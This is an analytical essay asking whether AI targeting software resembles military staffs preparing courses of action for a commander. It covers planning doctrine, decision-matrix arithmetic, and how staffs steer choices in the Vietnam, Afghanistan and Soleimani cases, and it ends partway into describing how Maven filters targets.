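# Is machine selection of targets like a staff's courses of action?

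## How a staff prepares courses of action for a commander

Military commanders usually have staff officers prepare a few different ways of carrying out a mission, called courses of action, and then choose between them. Armies have worked in roughly this way for more than a century. Software now does something that looks similar with targets. It finds, filters and ranks them before an officer approves an attack. One defense of the software is that commanders have always chosen from options someone else prepared, so it should not matter much if a machine now prepares them. Judging whether the two are really the same kind of thing requires first looking at how staffs prepare courses of action, both as the manuals describe it and as officers actually do it.

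A commander is the officer who holds legal authority over a force, decides what it will do and is responsible for the result. The staff are the officers who gather information for the commander, prepare options and write the orders. They divide the work by subject, such as intelligence, operations and logistics, and a chief of staff, or an executive officer in smaller units, coordinates their work. However senior or persuasive they are, staff officers have no authority to decide in the commander's place. The group that drafts the options can be small. According to *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), an Army paper on planning for large-scale combat operations, a division's plans cell has nine authorized posts in a headquarters that can have more than 580 people.

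A course of action, or COA, is a complete plan for carrying out a mission, which the staff offers as an alternative to others. Suppose a higher headquarters orders a brigade, a force of several thousand soldiers, to seize a river town and its bridge by dawn so that a division behind it can cross. One course of action might send most of the brigade over a ford north of the town while a smaller force makes a feint at the bridge. Another might land infantry by helicopter on the far bank and rush the bridge from both ends. Each covers the whole brigade and the whole task. The commander's choice sets the outline of the battle, and the artillery plan, the ammunition and the ambulance routes all follow from it.

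### Where the practice came from

The staff and the method have separate histories. After Napoleon beat Prussia in 1806, Prussian reformers trained a body of officers to study, plan and advise, and other armies copied it. The US Congress created an American general staff in 1903. The method grew out of the "estimate of the situation", in which a commander started from the mission, considered the enemy, the ground and the forces available, and reached a decision. Milan Vego, a professor of operational art at the US Naval War College, cites a Fort Leavenworth text on it from 1909 and a Naval War College lecture from 1912. In *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process*, Vego (2018) describes staff officers supplying information for the estimate while the commander did the reasoning personally.

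The headings in successive Army manuals suggest a growing emphasis on courses of action (COAs). Vego lists the five steps of the 1932 staff manual as mission, opposing forces, enemy situation, own situation and decision. The 1984 manual also had five steps, but three had courses of action in their titles. The cover of the 1997 edition, the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, shows seven: receipt of mission, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval and orders production. The headings probably overstate the change, since officers weighed possible plans under the older titles too. But the list used to end in "decision" and now has "approval" near its end, and Vego thinks the word matters.

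The seven steps are the core of what the Army calls the military decision-making process. Field Manual 5-0, the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), describes the process and replaced the planning chapters of an older manual on staff work. Headquarters that command several services together use Joint Publication 5-0. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* defines joint planning as a deliberate process for working out how to use military means to reach objectives at an acceptable level of risk. The joint process also has seven steps, and their headings in the contents list of the U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* are almost the same as the Army's. The Marine Corps process has six steps, but it is similar enough that its teaching material helps to explain the Army's.

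### From the mission to the order

The process starts when an order arrives from a higher headquarters. The staff collects maps, reports and that headquarters' plan, and works out how much time is available. As a rule of thumb, a headquarters keeps a third of that time for its own planning and leaves two thirds to the units below it, which must make their own plans. The commander immediately gives initial guidance on how long to spend, whether to use the full process or a shortened one, and sometimes how many options to prepare or what to avoid.

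Mission analysis comes next. The staff separates facts from assumptions, lists the tasks that the order states or implies, studies the ground, and estimates what the enemy is likely to do. In doctrine, this step takes the largest share of planning time. Pitts (2025), a retired colonel who spent years observing units in training, reports in *Planning* that Field Manual 5-0 proposes 30 percent of the available time for mission analysis and 20 percent for developing courses of action. If our brigade has eight hours to plan, that makes two hours and 24 minutes for the first and an hour and 36 minutes for the second.

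A good deal of framing happens here, before anyone has sketched an option. Pitts gives the example of an attack on a position behind an obstacle belt, which an enemy anti-tank platoon covers. If the attackers have engineers, he reasons, the hardest part is the anti-tank platoon, and the commander will want plans built around suppressing it. Without engineers, the hardest part is the obstacle itself, even though the enemy and the ground are the same. The staff might then propose to avoid closing on the position, ask higher headquarters for help, or destroy the anti-tank platoon first and then breach without engineers. A staff that misjudges which part is hardest will produce competent plans for the wrong problem, and the commander will have trouble seeing this from the plans alone.

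The commander intervenes a second time at the end of mission analysis, when the staff briefs its findings and proposes a mission statement, a sentence or two on who will do what, when, where and why. The commander approves the statement or changes it. The commander also issues an intent, which describes the result the force should bring about even if the plan fails, and gives the staff more specific guidance for developing options.

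The staff then develops courses of action. Officers look for the decisive point, estimate how much force they need there and elsewhere, and assign units to tasks. They use planning ratios as a rough guide. Pitts mentions the usual target of three attackers to one defender at a given point, and an Army planning guide's figure of 18 to one for breaking into defenses in a city. Each option may be no more than a one-page sketch with a short narrative. The commander can intervene again when the staff briefs him on these sketches. In the Marine Corps University's *4-56 COA Selection*, part of an online planning course, the officer playing the commander tells the staff that he may pick one of the courses of action, have one modified, or have two combined.

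The Army's COA analysis is mostly a wargame. For each option, the staff talks through the operation in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, with someone, usually from the intelligence section, playing the enemy. For example, if the brigade crosses at the ford, the enemy moves its reserve north. The brigade's artillery then has to hit the road the reserve will use, and the staff may find that the guns are out of range. The wargame exposes gaps and produces a synchronization matrix, a table of what each unit should be doing at each stage.

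Evaluation criteria, such as speed, expected losses, simplicity and surprise, define a good result and have to be set before the wargame. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists the commander's evaluation criteria among the inputs to the wargame. This order makes sense because officers who set the criteria in advance cannot change them to suit a favorite option. But the same document also lists, among the wargame's outputs, criteria and guidance for comparing the options. According to the Marine Corps University's *5-50 COA WG Brief*, the commander approves changes to the options after the wargame and may then give guidance on how to compare them. This lets commanders use what they learned from the game, but it also leaves room to adjust the criteria once everyone knows how the options did.

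The staff compares the surviving options against the criteria and recommends one at a decision briefing. The commander may approve it, approve another, modify one, or reject them all. Vego notes that if the commander rejects them all, the staff has to start developing courses of action again. Once the commander has chosen and issued final guidance, the staff turns the sketch into a full written order and gives it to the units that will carry it out. Pitts would have the commander refine the guidance once more before the order is final.

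By the time of the decision briefing, a commander who uses all of these opportunities to intervene has set the question, approved its wording, named the standards and sent options back for revision. Such a commander can understand the decision, give reasons for it and refuse it, and so can be its real author without having drafted any of the options. Much of the force of the precedent depends on this, and equally on whether commanders do use these opportunities.

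### The tests an option must pass

Before officers wargame an option, they check that it is suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete. These five screening criteria are pass or fail, and officers use separate evaluation criteria to rank the options that pass. The screening criteria have spread well beyond the US Army; the Sri Lanka Navy teaches the same five.

A course of action is suitable if it accomplishes the mission and fits the commander's intent and guidance. In the river example, bombing the bridge to trap the garrison in the town might defeat the enemy, but the plan is unsuitable because the division coming up behind needs the bridge. A plan is feasible if the force has the time, space and resources to carry it out. Crossing at two places at once is not feasible if both crossings need floating bridges and the brigade has equipment for only one.

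A course of action is acceptable if the objective justifies the expected losses. A daylight charge straight at the bridge might well take it by Friday, but it would fail this test if the staff expected to lose half the infantry and then be unable to hold the town against a counterattack. This test depends most on judgment, because somebody has to decide how many casualties a bridge is worth, and commanders will differ. Staff officers who apply the test are guessing how many their own commander would accept.

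An option is distinguishable if it differs significantly from the others. Crossing at the ford and crossing there an hour later with the same units are one course of action with two start times. Pitts notes that a plan needs to be distinguishable only if the staff builds more than one. A plan is complete if it covers everything the force must do from start to finish. One that gets the infantry into the town but leaves out who holds the bridge afterwards, or how the wounded get back across the river, is incomplete.

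The planning team does most of this screening. In the Marine Corps University's *4-52 COS Reminder*, the chief of staff tells planners to keep checking each proposal as they develop it, and says they normally revise or discard one that does not meet the criteria. This sensibly spares the commander from considering plans the brigade lacks the equipment to carry out, but it also means the commander usually doesn't see the discarded options. If a planner wrongly judges an option infeasible or not worth the losses, the commander won't learn of the mistake in the decision briefing unless somebody asks what else the team considered.

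### The arithmetic of a decision matrix

Army and Navy staffs have often used a decision matrix to compare the options that pass. Vego found one in the Army handbook and the Navy manual that he examined, but not in the Marine Corps manual. In a common version, officers rank the options on each criterion, with 1 for the best, and add up each option's ranks. The option with the lowest total is rated best.

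Suppose the brigade's staff compares two courses of action (COAs) on speed and expected losses. COA A is faster but has higher expected losses, so it ranks 1 on speed and 2 on losses. COA B ranks 2 and 1, so both total 3. The staff then decides that one criterion matters more and doubles the ranks for that criterion.

| | Speed | Losses | Total, equal weights | Total, speed doubled | Total, losses doubled |
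|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| COA B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Doubling the weight on speed makes A win by 4 to 5 (lower is better), while doubling the weight on losses makes B win by the same score. The winner changes even though nobody has learned anything new about the river, the enemy or the plans. In general, if speed has weight *w* and losses have weight *v*, then A scores *w* + 2*v* and B scores 2*w* + *v*, so A wins whenever *w* is even slightly larger than *v*. With two options and two criteria, the matrix therefore just restates the preference used to set the weights. With six or seven criteria, it helps the staff keep track of many small judgments, but the result still depends on the weights in the same way, and this is harder to spot.

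It therefore matters who sets the weights. In the U.S. Army, the chief of staff or executive officer commonly proposes them after receiving the commander's guidance, and the commander can change them. The instructions for weighting evaluation criteria have also contained errors, which the Army corrected in an April 2016 change to its staff manual of the time, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014).

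Ranks also discard the size of the differences between options. If A reaches the bridge ten minutes sooner and B is likely to save two hundred lives, the unweighted totals are still 3 and 3. The result can also depend on which other options are included. Suppose the staff adds a COA C, slower than A but faster than B, and costlier in lives than either. On speed the ranks are now A, C, B, and on losses B, A, C, so A totals 3, B totals 4 and C totals 5. C is worse than A on both counts, so no commander would choose it, but adding it breaks the tie in A's favor. Staffs use the term "throwaway" for an option they include so that the commander will reject it, and its possible effect on how the other options compare is one more reason to care about the practice.

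The matrix is still useful because officers have to write down what they think matters, and a commander who reads the table can ask why speed counts double. The danger is in treating the total as a finding. Vego has a similar worry about numerical methods in general. He accepts them as an aid in estimating combat power but does not want calculations to drive the analysis, because morale, the will to fight and the enemy's intentions are hard to measure.

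### What happens in real headquarters

Vego's main complaint is that staff procedure has crowded out the commander's own reasoning. He thinks the manuals have confused deciding what to do with planning how to do it, and that the growing mass of planning detail has left little room for the decision. His best evidence is the accumulation of steps. Mission analysis in the Army documents he examined has 18 substeps, and the commander's intent, which he regards as one of the most important parts, comes fifteenth. The Marine Corps manual suggests about 19 evaluation criteria, where older practice used about four. A course of action was once a plain statement of who does what and where. It has become what he calls a "mini-plan", with boundaries, phases and supply arrangements, which makes it harder to see how the options differ.

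Vego objects most to the briefings that staffs prepare for the commander at almost every step, and asks why a commander who is deeply involved would need them. He thinks a tactical commander should ideally receive none. He would have the commander write the estimate alone, drawing on the staff's contributions, consider each friendly option against each enemy option, and finish with a separate step labeled as the decision.

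If Vego is right, the precedent is rather different from what the manuals present, because the openings described above become moments when a commander reacts to slides. But his evidence comes almost entirely from documents, and the manuals he used date from roughly 2013 to 2017. He shows how the procedure could sideline a commander, but he did not observe headquarters to measure how often that happened. In the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, doctrine director Rich Creed said his office had since consolidated the key material from three manuals into two. This partly addresses Vego's complaint about overlapping documents, but hardly addresses his complaint about who does the thinking.

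People who have watched staffs at work report something close to what he feared, but for a different reason. Pitts, who observed battalions at the Army's training center in Hohenfels, Germany, writes that commanders are often absent from planning by their own choice, not because the staff crowds them out, and that not all of them give guidance at the points where doctrine calls for it. He says wargames usually take place in the middle of the night, and tired participants soon answer "no change" to each turn. An option that has been through a wargame like that has had very little testing, even though its matrix is complete.

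Harrell describes a more organized form of the same shortcut at division level. He draws on the Mission Command Training Program, which runs large exercises for division and corps staffs. In the daily schedule its observers typically see, planners develop a concept and pass it straight to the officers who plan strikes, without first analyzing the course of action. Divisions also tend to squeeze development and analysis into one meeting, which Harrell says does not work because the analysis needs a finished option. He estimates that a properly manned plans cell should be able to complete the process in about two days, but writes that doing all of it every day is not realistic, especially for several courses of action.

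These reports come from training, where observers look for faults, and Pitts says that the staffs he saw had invariably just formed. Experienced wartime staffs may do better, but the foreword to an earlier Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, describes very short planning time and omitted steps in actual operations as well as in training. The manual describes a commander choosing among several fully developed and tested options, but that is probably a poor description of an ordinary day in a fast-moving campaign.

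Much earlier, psychologists had raised a more basic doubt about whether experienced people choose by comparing options at all. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 veteran fire commanders about difficult incidents and identified 156 decision points in their accounts. They found signs of a side-by-side comparison of options at fewer than 12 percent of those points. In about four cases out of five, the commander recognized a familiar type of situation and thought of an action that usually suits it. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making. The commander imagines carrying out the action, adjusts it if something looks likely to go wrong, and moves to another only if it cannot be fixed.

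Unlike a staff officer, a fire commander has only seconds or minutes to decide, and has seen hundreds of fires. But Jon Fallesen of the Army Research Institute, who reviewed studies of tactical planning in *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (1993), also described officers departing from the prescribed way of generating and comparing options. Both works are decades old, and neither gives a figure for how often a division staff today seriously compares three plans.

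How well the recognition model applies depends mostly on the commander's experience of the kind of fight at hand. Pitts observes that commanders are usually the most experienced people in their units but may be new to the type of formation, ground or mission. He warns that an officer who has trained six times in the desert will plan a desert battle the seventh time, even in the hills and narrow tracks of southern Germany. Recognition fails here because the officer applies a familiar pattern to unfamiliar ground. A second and a third option might help, if only by prompting someone to ask why the options look so different.

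The research also complicates the appeal to precedent. The defense of targeting software relies on a commander choosing freely among options that others framed, but staffs don't always work that way. Sometimes an experienced commander thinks of the plan personally and the staff fills in the details, which makes the decision more fully the commander's than the argument needs. In other cases the staff brings a single plan and the commander approves it, so the staff has in effect made the decision.

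Defenders of the process accept most of the observed failings and blame them on poor training. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introducing a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, calls the method "a proven process" that needs an involved commander and a staff that has mastered it. He writes that observers at the training centers consistently find that commanders and staffs do better when they have practiced the process beforehand. Harrell lists steps that staffs skipped, but still wants the process to be the division's primary planning method. When there is no time for it, he suggests the shorter rapid decision-making and synchronization process, in which officers adjust an existing order instead of writing a new one. The Army has also begun looking for other ways to plan faster. Jensen (2026), in *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration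 to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, describes its research laboratory testing planning software called COA-GPT.

Staff work also helps units coordinate, a practical benefit that has little to do with choosing well. Pitts describes a British battle group whose commander issued only his intent. Two tank companies attacked boldly, on a wide front and at different times, and the enemy destroyed them one after the other. Hundreds of people have to know where to be and when, and a commander's good judgment is not enough to ensure that they do. Vego could reply that he wants detailed plans too, but only after the decision and separately from it, and the story does not really count against that position.

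Another of Pitts's stories is harder to interpret. An airborne battalion had planned an airfield seizure weeks ahead. Graduates of the Army's staff courses wrote the plan, and an experienced commander approved it. It covered the airborne operation in detail, but for everything after the drop it had only a route from the drop zones to the airfield and a circle around the airfield. After the exercise went badly, Pitts asked the same people to draw the plan they wished they had used, this time starting with the commander's guidance. It took them 15 minutes, and Pitts judged the result much better. Some of the improvement must be hindsight, since they had just fought the battle. Pitts takes the episode as a lesson in planning to the right level of detail, while a follower of Klein would say that the officers now recognized the situation.

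The defenders' evidence therefore does not support their claim that the process is proven. The observers compare trained staffs with untrained ones, and a unit that drills its planning hard has probably drilled everything else hard too. To find out whether comparing several options leads to better decisions than thoroughly critiquing one good option, researchers would have to give similar staffs the same mission and the same amount of time, and have them plan it both ways.

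## How staffs steer the choice they prepare

Comparing options can help a commander only if the options are real, and often some are not. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025) describes staffs that habitually produce one directed course of action "with two throwaways". Brender is a retired major who has taught the planning process and was once chief of operations at the Army's National Training Center. He is reporting his impression as an instructor and gives no count.

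"Directed" means that the commander has already told the staff which plan to develop, so the two throwaways in Brender's example have little effect on the choice. Nobody expects the commander to pick them, and the staff adds them because the manual asks for three plans. But when the staff has a favorite and the commander doesn't know it, throwaways make the staff's decision look like the commander's. Someone reading the file afterwards could not tell the two situations apart, because both leave three options, a completed matrix and an approval.

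Brender argues that genuine alternatives are worth developing, even if the staff spends days or weeks on two plans that it will discard. Unlike a throwaway, a rejected plan that could have worked can become a branch plan, which the force switches to if conditions change, or the basis of a deception, which the enemy will believe because the plan was feasible. In the river example, a brigade that chooses the ford can fall back on a properly developed helicopter plan if the ford floods. Visible preparations for a helicopter landing might also keep the enemy's reserve in the wrong place.

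Brender has planners list the main risks to the mission and find more than one general way to counter each, so that the staff has real alternatives. For example, artillery could suppress enemy air defenses, or a deception could distract them. The staff then compares plans by how much they reduce the two to four biggest risks. Brender always gives risks to the mission more weight than risks to the force, but lets the planner decide how much more.

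That discretion can decide the result. Suppose the staff uses one mission risk, arriving late, and two risks to the force. Plan A ranks first on lateness, and plan B ranks first on both of the others. If lateness has weight *m* and the other two have weight 1 each, A scores *m* + 4 and B scores 2*m* + 2. The lower total wins, so A wins if *m* is above 2, B wins if it is below 2, and they tie at 2. Brender's examples of weights are twice and three times as important, which give a tie and a win for A, respectively. His method would remove fake alternatives, but a planner could still determine which real one wins.

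### The means of steering

Leaving an option out is the simplest way to steer a commander, and the hardest to notice. A commander can find faults in a plan the staff presents, but has to think of a missing one unaided. Planners who dislike helicopters can rule out an air assault during screening by judging the weather too risky. The US nuclear war plan of the early 1960s was an extreme case, since it left a president very little choice.

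Staff officers can also add options. They can include a decoy, such as a slower and bloodier version of the plan they favor, to make that plan look better. Or they can make the plan look moderate by choosing a more extreme option on either side of it. Crossing at the ford looks moderate when the alternatives are a daylight charge at the bridge and a week's wait for reinforcements.

A staff can also steer the choice less visibly, through the criteria and their weights. If it prefers the ford, it can adjust the weights or add a criterion that favors it, such as simplicity. Brender's method excludes anything planners cannot measure, including public sentiment and the enemy's resolve, so a plan whose main advantage is in one of those areas gets no credit for that advantage.

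The briefer can also steer the choice by presenting the favorite last, after everyone has heard what is wrong with the others, or by giving it most of the briefing time. Or the briefer can say that the staff is working toward one plan and will continue unless the commander objects, so that silence counts as agreement.

Staff officers can steer a choice in good faith. Those who think a plan is best will tend to describe it favorably, and those who think they know what the commander wants will tend to supply it. Wharton (2024), in *What Are My Options?*, advises staff officers to learn how their commander views risk and where he will accept it. Wharton, a battalion commander himself, means this as a way to prepare useful options, but the same knowledge would be just as useful for persuading the commander to choose a particular one.

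### Vietnam, November 1964

In late 1964 the United States was supporting a South Vietnamese government that was losing ground to communist insurgents, whom North Vietnam supplied and directed. President Lyndon Johnson appointed a working group to re-examine policy and bring him alternatives. Its members came from the State Department, the Pentagon's civilian side, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers. William Bundy of the State Department chaired the group. He and John McNaughton of the Pentagon drafted the summary of the options, according to the document list in the State Department's *XII. Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7*.

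Johnson heard about the work on November 19. In the official account of that discussion, the State Department's *417. Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk described three alternatives. These were a negotiated settlement on any terms available, a sharp increase in military pressure on North Vietnam, and something "in between". Johnson asked to hear them again, and this time William Bundy described them:

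- Option A was to continue as at present, with reprisals for any further spectacular attacks.
- Option B was a fast squeeze, a systematic program of increasingly intense attacks on the North.
- Option C was a slow, controlled squeeze meant to bring about negotiations.

The second description no longer included Rusk's first alternative. The account doesn't mention anyone remarking on this, but it is only a summary, which an aide drafted five days later.

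Johnson nevertheless knew which option the planners preferred and which argument was unfinished. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser and William's brother, told him that the planners were leaning toward C and would keep doing so unless he indicated otherwise. He also told Johnson that work had not advanced on a "devil's advocate" paper making the case for negotiation and withdrawal. Rusk and William Bundy replied that George Ball, the under secretary of state, had made some progress with it. Rusk promised that no option would gather irresistible momentum. In the account, Johnson asks that the military take part before anyone makes firm decisions, but he doesn't ask anyone to finish the paper.

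It was much harder for him to see how the options were changing. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, traces the drafts through November. Option A came to include some low-level pressure on the North. Option B became faster and in effect lost its negotiating element, while C grew tougher until it resembled the original B. One member of the group, Robert Johnson, objected that the new C differed little from B. By the end of the month all three options included military pressure on the North, on terms so unrealistic that they effectively ruled out early negotiations. Yet the State Department's *370. Editorial Note* shows that an October paper in William Bundy's files had listed five options, three of which involved negotiating. An Army instructor would probably have rejected the final three options because they were not distinguishable.

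The pressure to narrow the options came from several sides. Admiral Lloyd Mustin, the Joint Chiefs' representative, objected forcefully when the group discussed fallback positions, and the group downgraded them. But the Chiefs also objected to how their own views were presented. They wrote that Option B was "not a valid formulation" of any military view they knew of, and proposed programs that a president could control and stop. The Pentagon's historians think it fairly clear that supporters of C had attributed an extreme version of B to the Chiefs. They also think it possible that the planners made B harsh partly so that higher authority would find it unattractive. The attribution is a reasonable inference from the Chiefs' documented objection, but the motive is conjecture.

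The group probably preferred C, although the chronology in the Pentagon Papers has it favoring B. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told Johnson that all the planners were leaning toward C, and Ford (1964), in *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers*, refers to C as the recommended option. Harold Ford was the CIA's member of the group, so his description and McNamara's should outweigh a line in a later chronology.

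Ford's memorandum also shows that people inside the government challenged the framing. He and three colleagues agreed that the United States had to do something new, but they sent their director questions that they wanted answered before it adopted C. Ball had also written a dissenting memorandum. He told WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that he did not send it to Johnson immediately because the president was busy campaigning. He let three colleagues decide whether to pass it on, and they did not, though he was sure they would have if he had asked. The National Security Archive's *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later* repeats a more serious charge from the biographer Kai Bird, that Rusk and McNamara suppressed a dovish memorandum by William Bundy himself. That claim is secondhand, and Ball's account suggests that some dissent failed to reach Johnson for more ordinary reasons.

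In the last stage, Johnson's senior advisers narrowed the choice further by combining parts of A and C into one recommendation in two phases. Someone then deleted the summary of the Chiefs' views from the paper, which left an appearance of unity. The historians inferred this from notations on a surviving draft, and they are not certain that the advisers' meeting produced the changes. On December 1 Johnson approved the first phase and accepted in principle the second, a campaign of escalating air strikes on the North. The historians conclude that the process had precluded "any real Presidential choice among viable options".

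Part of the narrowing may have been officials giving Johnson what they believed he wanted, rather than planners deceiving him, because the historians think the group was probably receiving some guidance from the White House. Johnson also questioned the advice he received. Ball recalled in an interview published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, that Johnson challenged his later memoranda page by page and made him defend them in meetings. Johnson could use such challenges to correct what his staff gave him, but he did so mostly after the escalation had begun, and Ball did not think his own papers led the other advisers to reconsider their basic premises.

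### Afghanistan, autumn 2009

In 2009 President Barack Obama objected to how his options for the war in Afghanistan were framed. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the war, wanted more troops and offered options of roughly 10,000, 40,000 and 85,000, of which he favored 40,000. Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010) reconstructs the debate, largely from meeting notes and interviews with participants. In the journalist's account, Obama complained that he did not really have several options, because the largest was unrealistic and others amounted to much the same thing. At a meeting on November 11 he declined to choose from the revised list and asked for further changes, including a faster deployment.

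The numbers are well documented, but their purpose is an inference. The option of 85,000 looks like a decoy because the armed forces could not readily have supplied that many soldiers, but McChrystal may simply have been estimating what a full counterinsurgency campaign would need. Woodward's account of a smaller option is more troubling. General James Cartwright, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, worked on a plan for about 20,000 troops that Vice President Joe Biden wanted to consider. According to Woodward, Cartwright's superior, Admiral Mike Mullen, resisted sending it to the White House. If that is right, Obama learned of the missing option only because Biden was looking for it.

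Obama had other ways to correct the framing. He took about three months to decide, held many meetings, and heard from an ambassador in Kabul who opposed the troop request. But McChrystal's bleak assessment of the war had leaked to the newspapers in September, which helped Obama's critics and made it harder for him to refuse the general. In December he announced that he would send 30,000 troops and start withdrawing them in July 2011. With the several thousand that allies promised, the total was not far from the 40,000 McChrystal had wanted. Obama changed the number of troops much less than he changed the timetable and the terms.

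### Iran, January 2020

Steering can also backfire, as when a president picks an option his staff didn't expect him to take. Qassem Soleimani commanded the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad. After Iranian-led violence in Iraq, senior American officers included killing him among the responses they offered President Donald Trump. The other options were strikes on Iranian ships, missile facilities or Iranian-backed militias in Iraq, according to Business Insider's summary of a *New York Times* report. The officers considered killing Soleimani the most extreme option and did not think Trump would choose it, according to the *Times* report, which Firstpost reprinted. The *Times* reporters added that Pentagon officials had often given presidents improbable options since 2001 to make others more palatable.

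On December 28, Trump rejected killing Soleimani and authorized strikes on a militia instead. A few days later, after watching television coverage of the attack on the US embassy in Baghdad, he ordered the killing. An American drone strike killed Soleimani at Baghdad airport on January 3.

The strike and what officials said publicly to justify it are not in dispute. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper spoke of an attack on Americans that was "days" away but gave few details, according to WNYC's *Trump, Pompeo, Esper Defend Killing Of Soleimani; Iranians Vow Revenge* (2020). The decoy story is less certain. Many outlets reported it, but their versions go back to the *Times*, whose sources were unnamed defense and administration officials, as Bloomberg's *Pentagon Officials Stunned by Trump’s Order on Soleimani* points out. Officials who regretted the decision would have had a reason to say they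 never meant the option seriously. Dawn, citing the *Times*, reported that Presidents George W. Bush and Obama had both been given the same option and rejected it as too provocative. Since three presidents were given the option, it may have been a standing contingency plan as much as a decoy.

Trump could see the options on the list, but perhaps not which ones the officers who wrote it considered serious. None of the reports suggests that he noticed a decoy. Officials had some chance to correct the choice. Al-Monitor's *Pentagon pushed back internally on strike against Iranian military leader* (2020) reports that Pentagon officials were split over the strike in the days before the order, and Bloomberg mentions disputes over the intelligence. Officials also had at least some time to argue after the decision, because intelligence services still had to find Soleimani, as The Times of Israel's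 *Advisers were concerned Iran no longer feared a US response* describes. But it is awkward for officials to tell a president that he has picked the option they did not mean him to choose, since he could fairly assume that they were prepared to carry out anything they had put on the list.

### What carries over to a field commander

Johnson, Obama and Trump had not been career officers, and many of the officials who briefed them led departments with interests of their own. A brigade commander has spent years on staffs and may well have written throwaway options. Wharton, for instance, was a battalion operations officer before he commanded a battalion. This experience makes a commander better placed than a president to spot a decoy. A commander also has more control over the staff, because its officers work for the commander and receive the commander's guidance before they start drafting.

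Wharton's own practice would make steering difficult. As a captain he thought a staff officer should bring the boss a solution, and he got lukewarm responses. He now asks for all the available options that meet the commander's screening criteria, along with some suggested combinations. If the commander prefers a combination that nobody suggested, the staff should be ready to show its cumulative risk. The staff still decides which options meet the criteria, but the commander can choose from many more parts than three finished plans would provide. This is one officer's advice, however, and Pitts's observations of absent commanders suggest that many others don't follow it.

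In other respects a field commander is worse off. Johnson had Ball and the CIA, and Obama had Biden, an ambassador and three months to decide. A commander with eight hours to plan has few advisers outside the headquarters and no independent team working on the plan that the staff dropped. The staff can still steer the commander in all the same ways, since these require only a small group that prepares options and a busy person who decides. Training and authority replace some of the protection that rival advisers gave Obama, but only if the commander uses them.

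### Normal practice or known defect

People draw two opposite lessons from cases like these. One is that framing is normal, because somebody has to reduce countless possible plans to a few and nobody can do that neutrally. Armies and governments have accepted the results. The *Times* reporters wrote that Pentagon officials often offered improbable options, but did not suggest that this relieved presidents of responsibility for their decisions. Bush and Obama had seen the extreme option and turned it down.

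The other lesson is that steering was always a defect, which institutions tolerated because other safeguards limited the damage. Friend, Karlin and Schulman take a similar view in *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?*, where they argue that bad military options should not reach any president's desk. Their remedy would solve the decoy problem but rely more on omission, because officials would decide which options are bad and the president would not see the ones they removed.

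The word "framing" covers both selecting options and disguising that selection, and the cases suggest that people have tolerated only the first. Nobody in 1964 or 2009 objected to planners selecting options, which is unavoidable. The Joint Chiefs objected when others attributed an extreme plan to them, Obama objected when several options turned out to be nearly the same, and Brender objects to plans that nobody intends to use. Disguised selection is also common, but people tend to complain when they discover it.

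The second lesson therefore fits better, although the safeguards were weaker than it implies. Obama got new options because he had time and rival advisers, but much of the dissent in 1964 either never reached the president or was absorbed into a compromise. Anyone who cites human staffs as a precedent for software is also relying on those safeguards, which have an uneven record.

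## What targeting software selects, ranks and leaves out

Targeting software drops candidates in a series of fixed steps, so what it leaves out can be described fairly exactly, unlike the options that planners often drop in conversation without a record. Such software is a type of AI decision-support system, which analyzes data and offers assessments or recommendations to a person who formally decides. The main American example is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, partly because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch.

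By late 2026 Maven was in routine use. A deputy defense secretary's memo in March directed that it become a program of record, with stable funding, and *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes every combatant command, the top level of US operational headquarters, as already using it. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives a Pentagon official's count from September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves, in October, and that the government owns the platform, which was developed by Palantir, a data-analysis company. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). That must save a lot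 of work, but it also leaves fewer other systems where a target missing from Maven might turn up.

### From an image to an approved strike

Suppose that, in the river example, the enemy has hidden a rocket launcher in an orchard north of the town. A satellite, drone or radar first has to cover the orchard. Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a primer from the Washington research center CSIS. If none of the sources picks up the launcher, it never becomes a candidate, and the later steps cannot add it.

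A computer-vision model then searches the image. Engineers train it on labeled pictures of launchers, guns, radars and so on, and it gives each suspicious patch of a new image a label and a score. The patch in the orchard might get "rocket launcher" and 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score isn't necessarily the probability that the patch is a launcher. Perhaps only 40 of every 100 patches that score 0.72 are launchers, and the proportion can change with the landscape. Normally, only detections that score above a set threshold go forward. In Maven, the detection appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen.

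People check it next. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, which a targeting officer wrote around the middle of 2023, describes how this worked at the Army corps that did most to develop Maven for targeting. Everyone on the staff sees the detections in real time. Analysts accept or reject them, and their answers help to improve the model. The staff also checks each detection against three documents that the commander has approved in advance:

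- The high-payoff target list names the kinds of enemy equipment whose loss would help most.
- Target selection standards define how accurate and how recent a report must be before anyone acts on it.
- The attack guidance matrix lays down how to attack each kind of target, and how soon.

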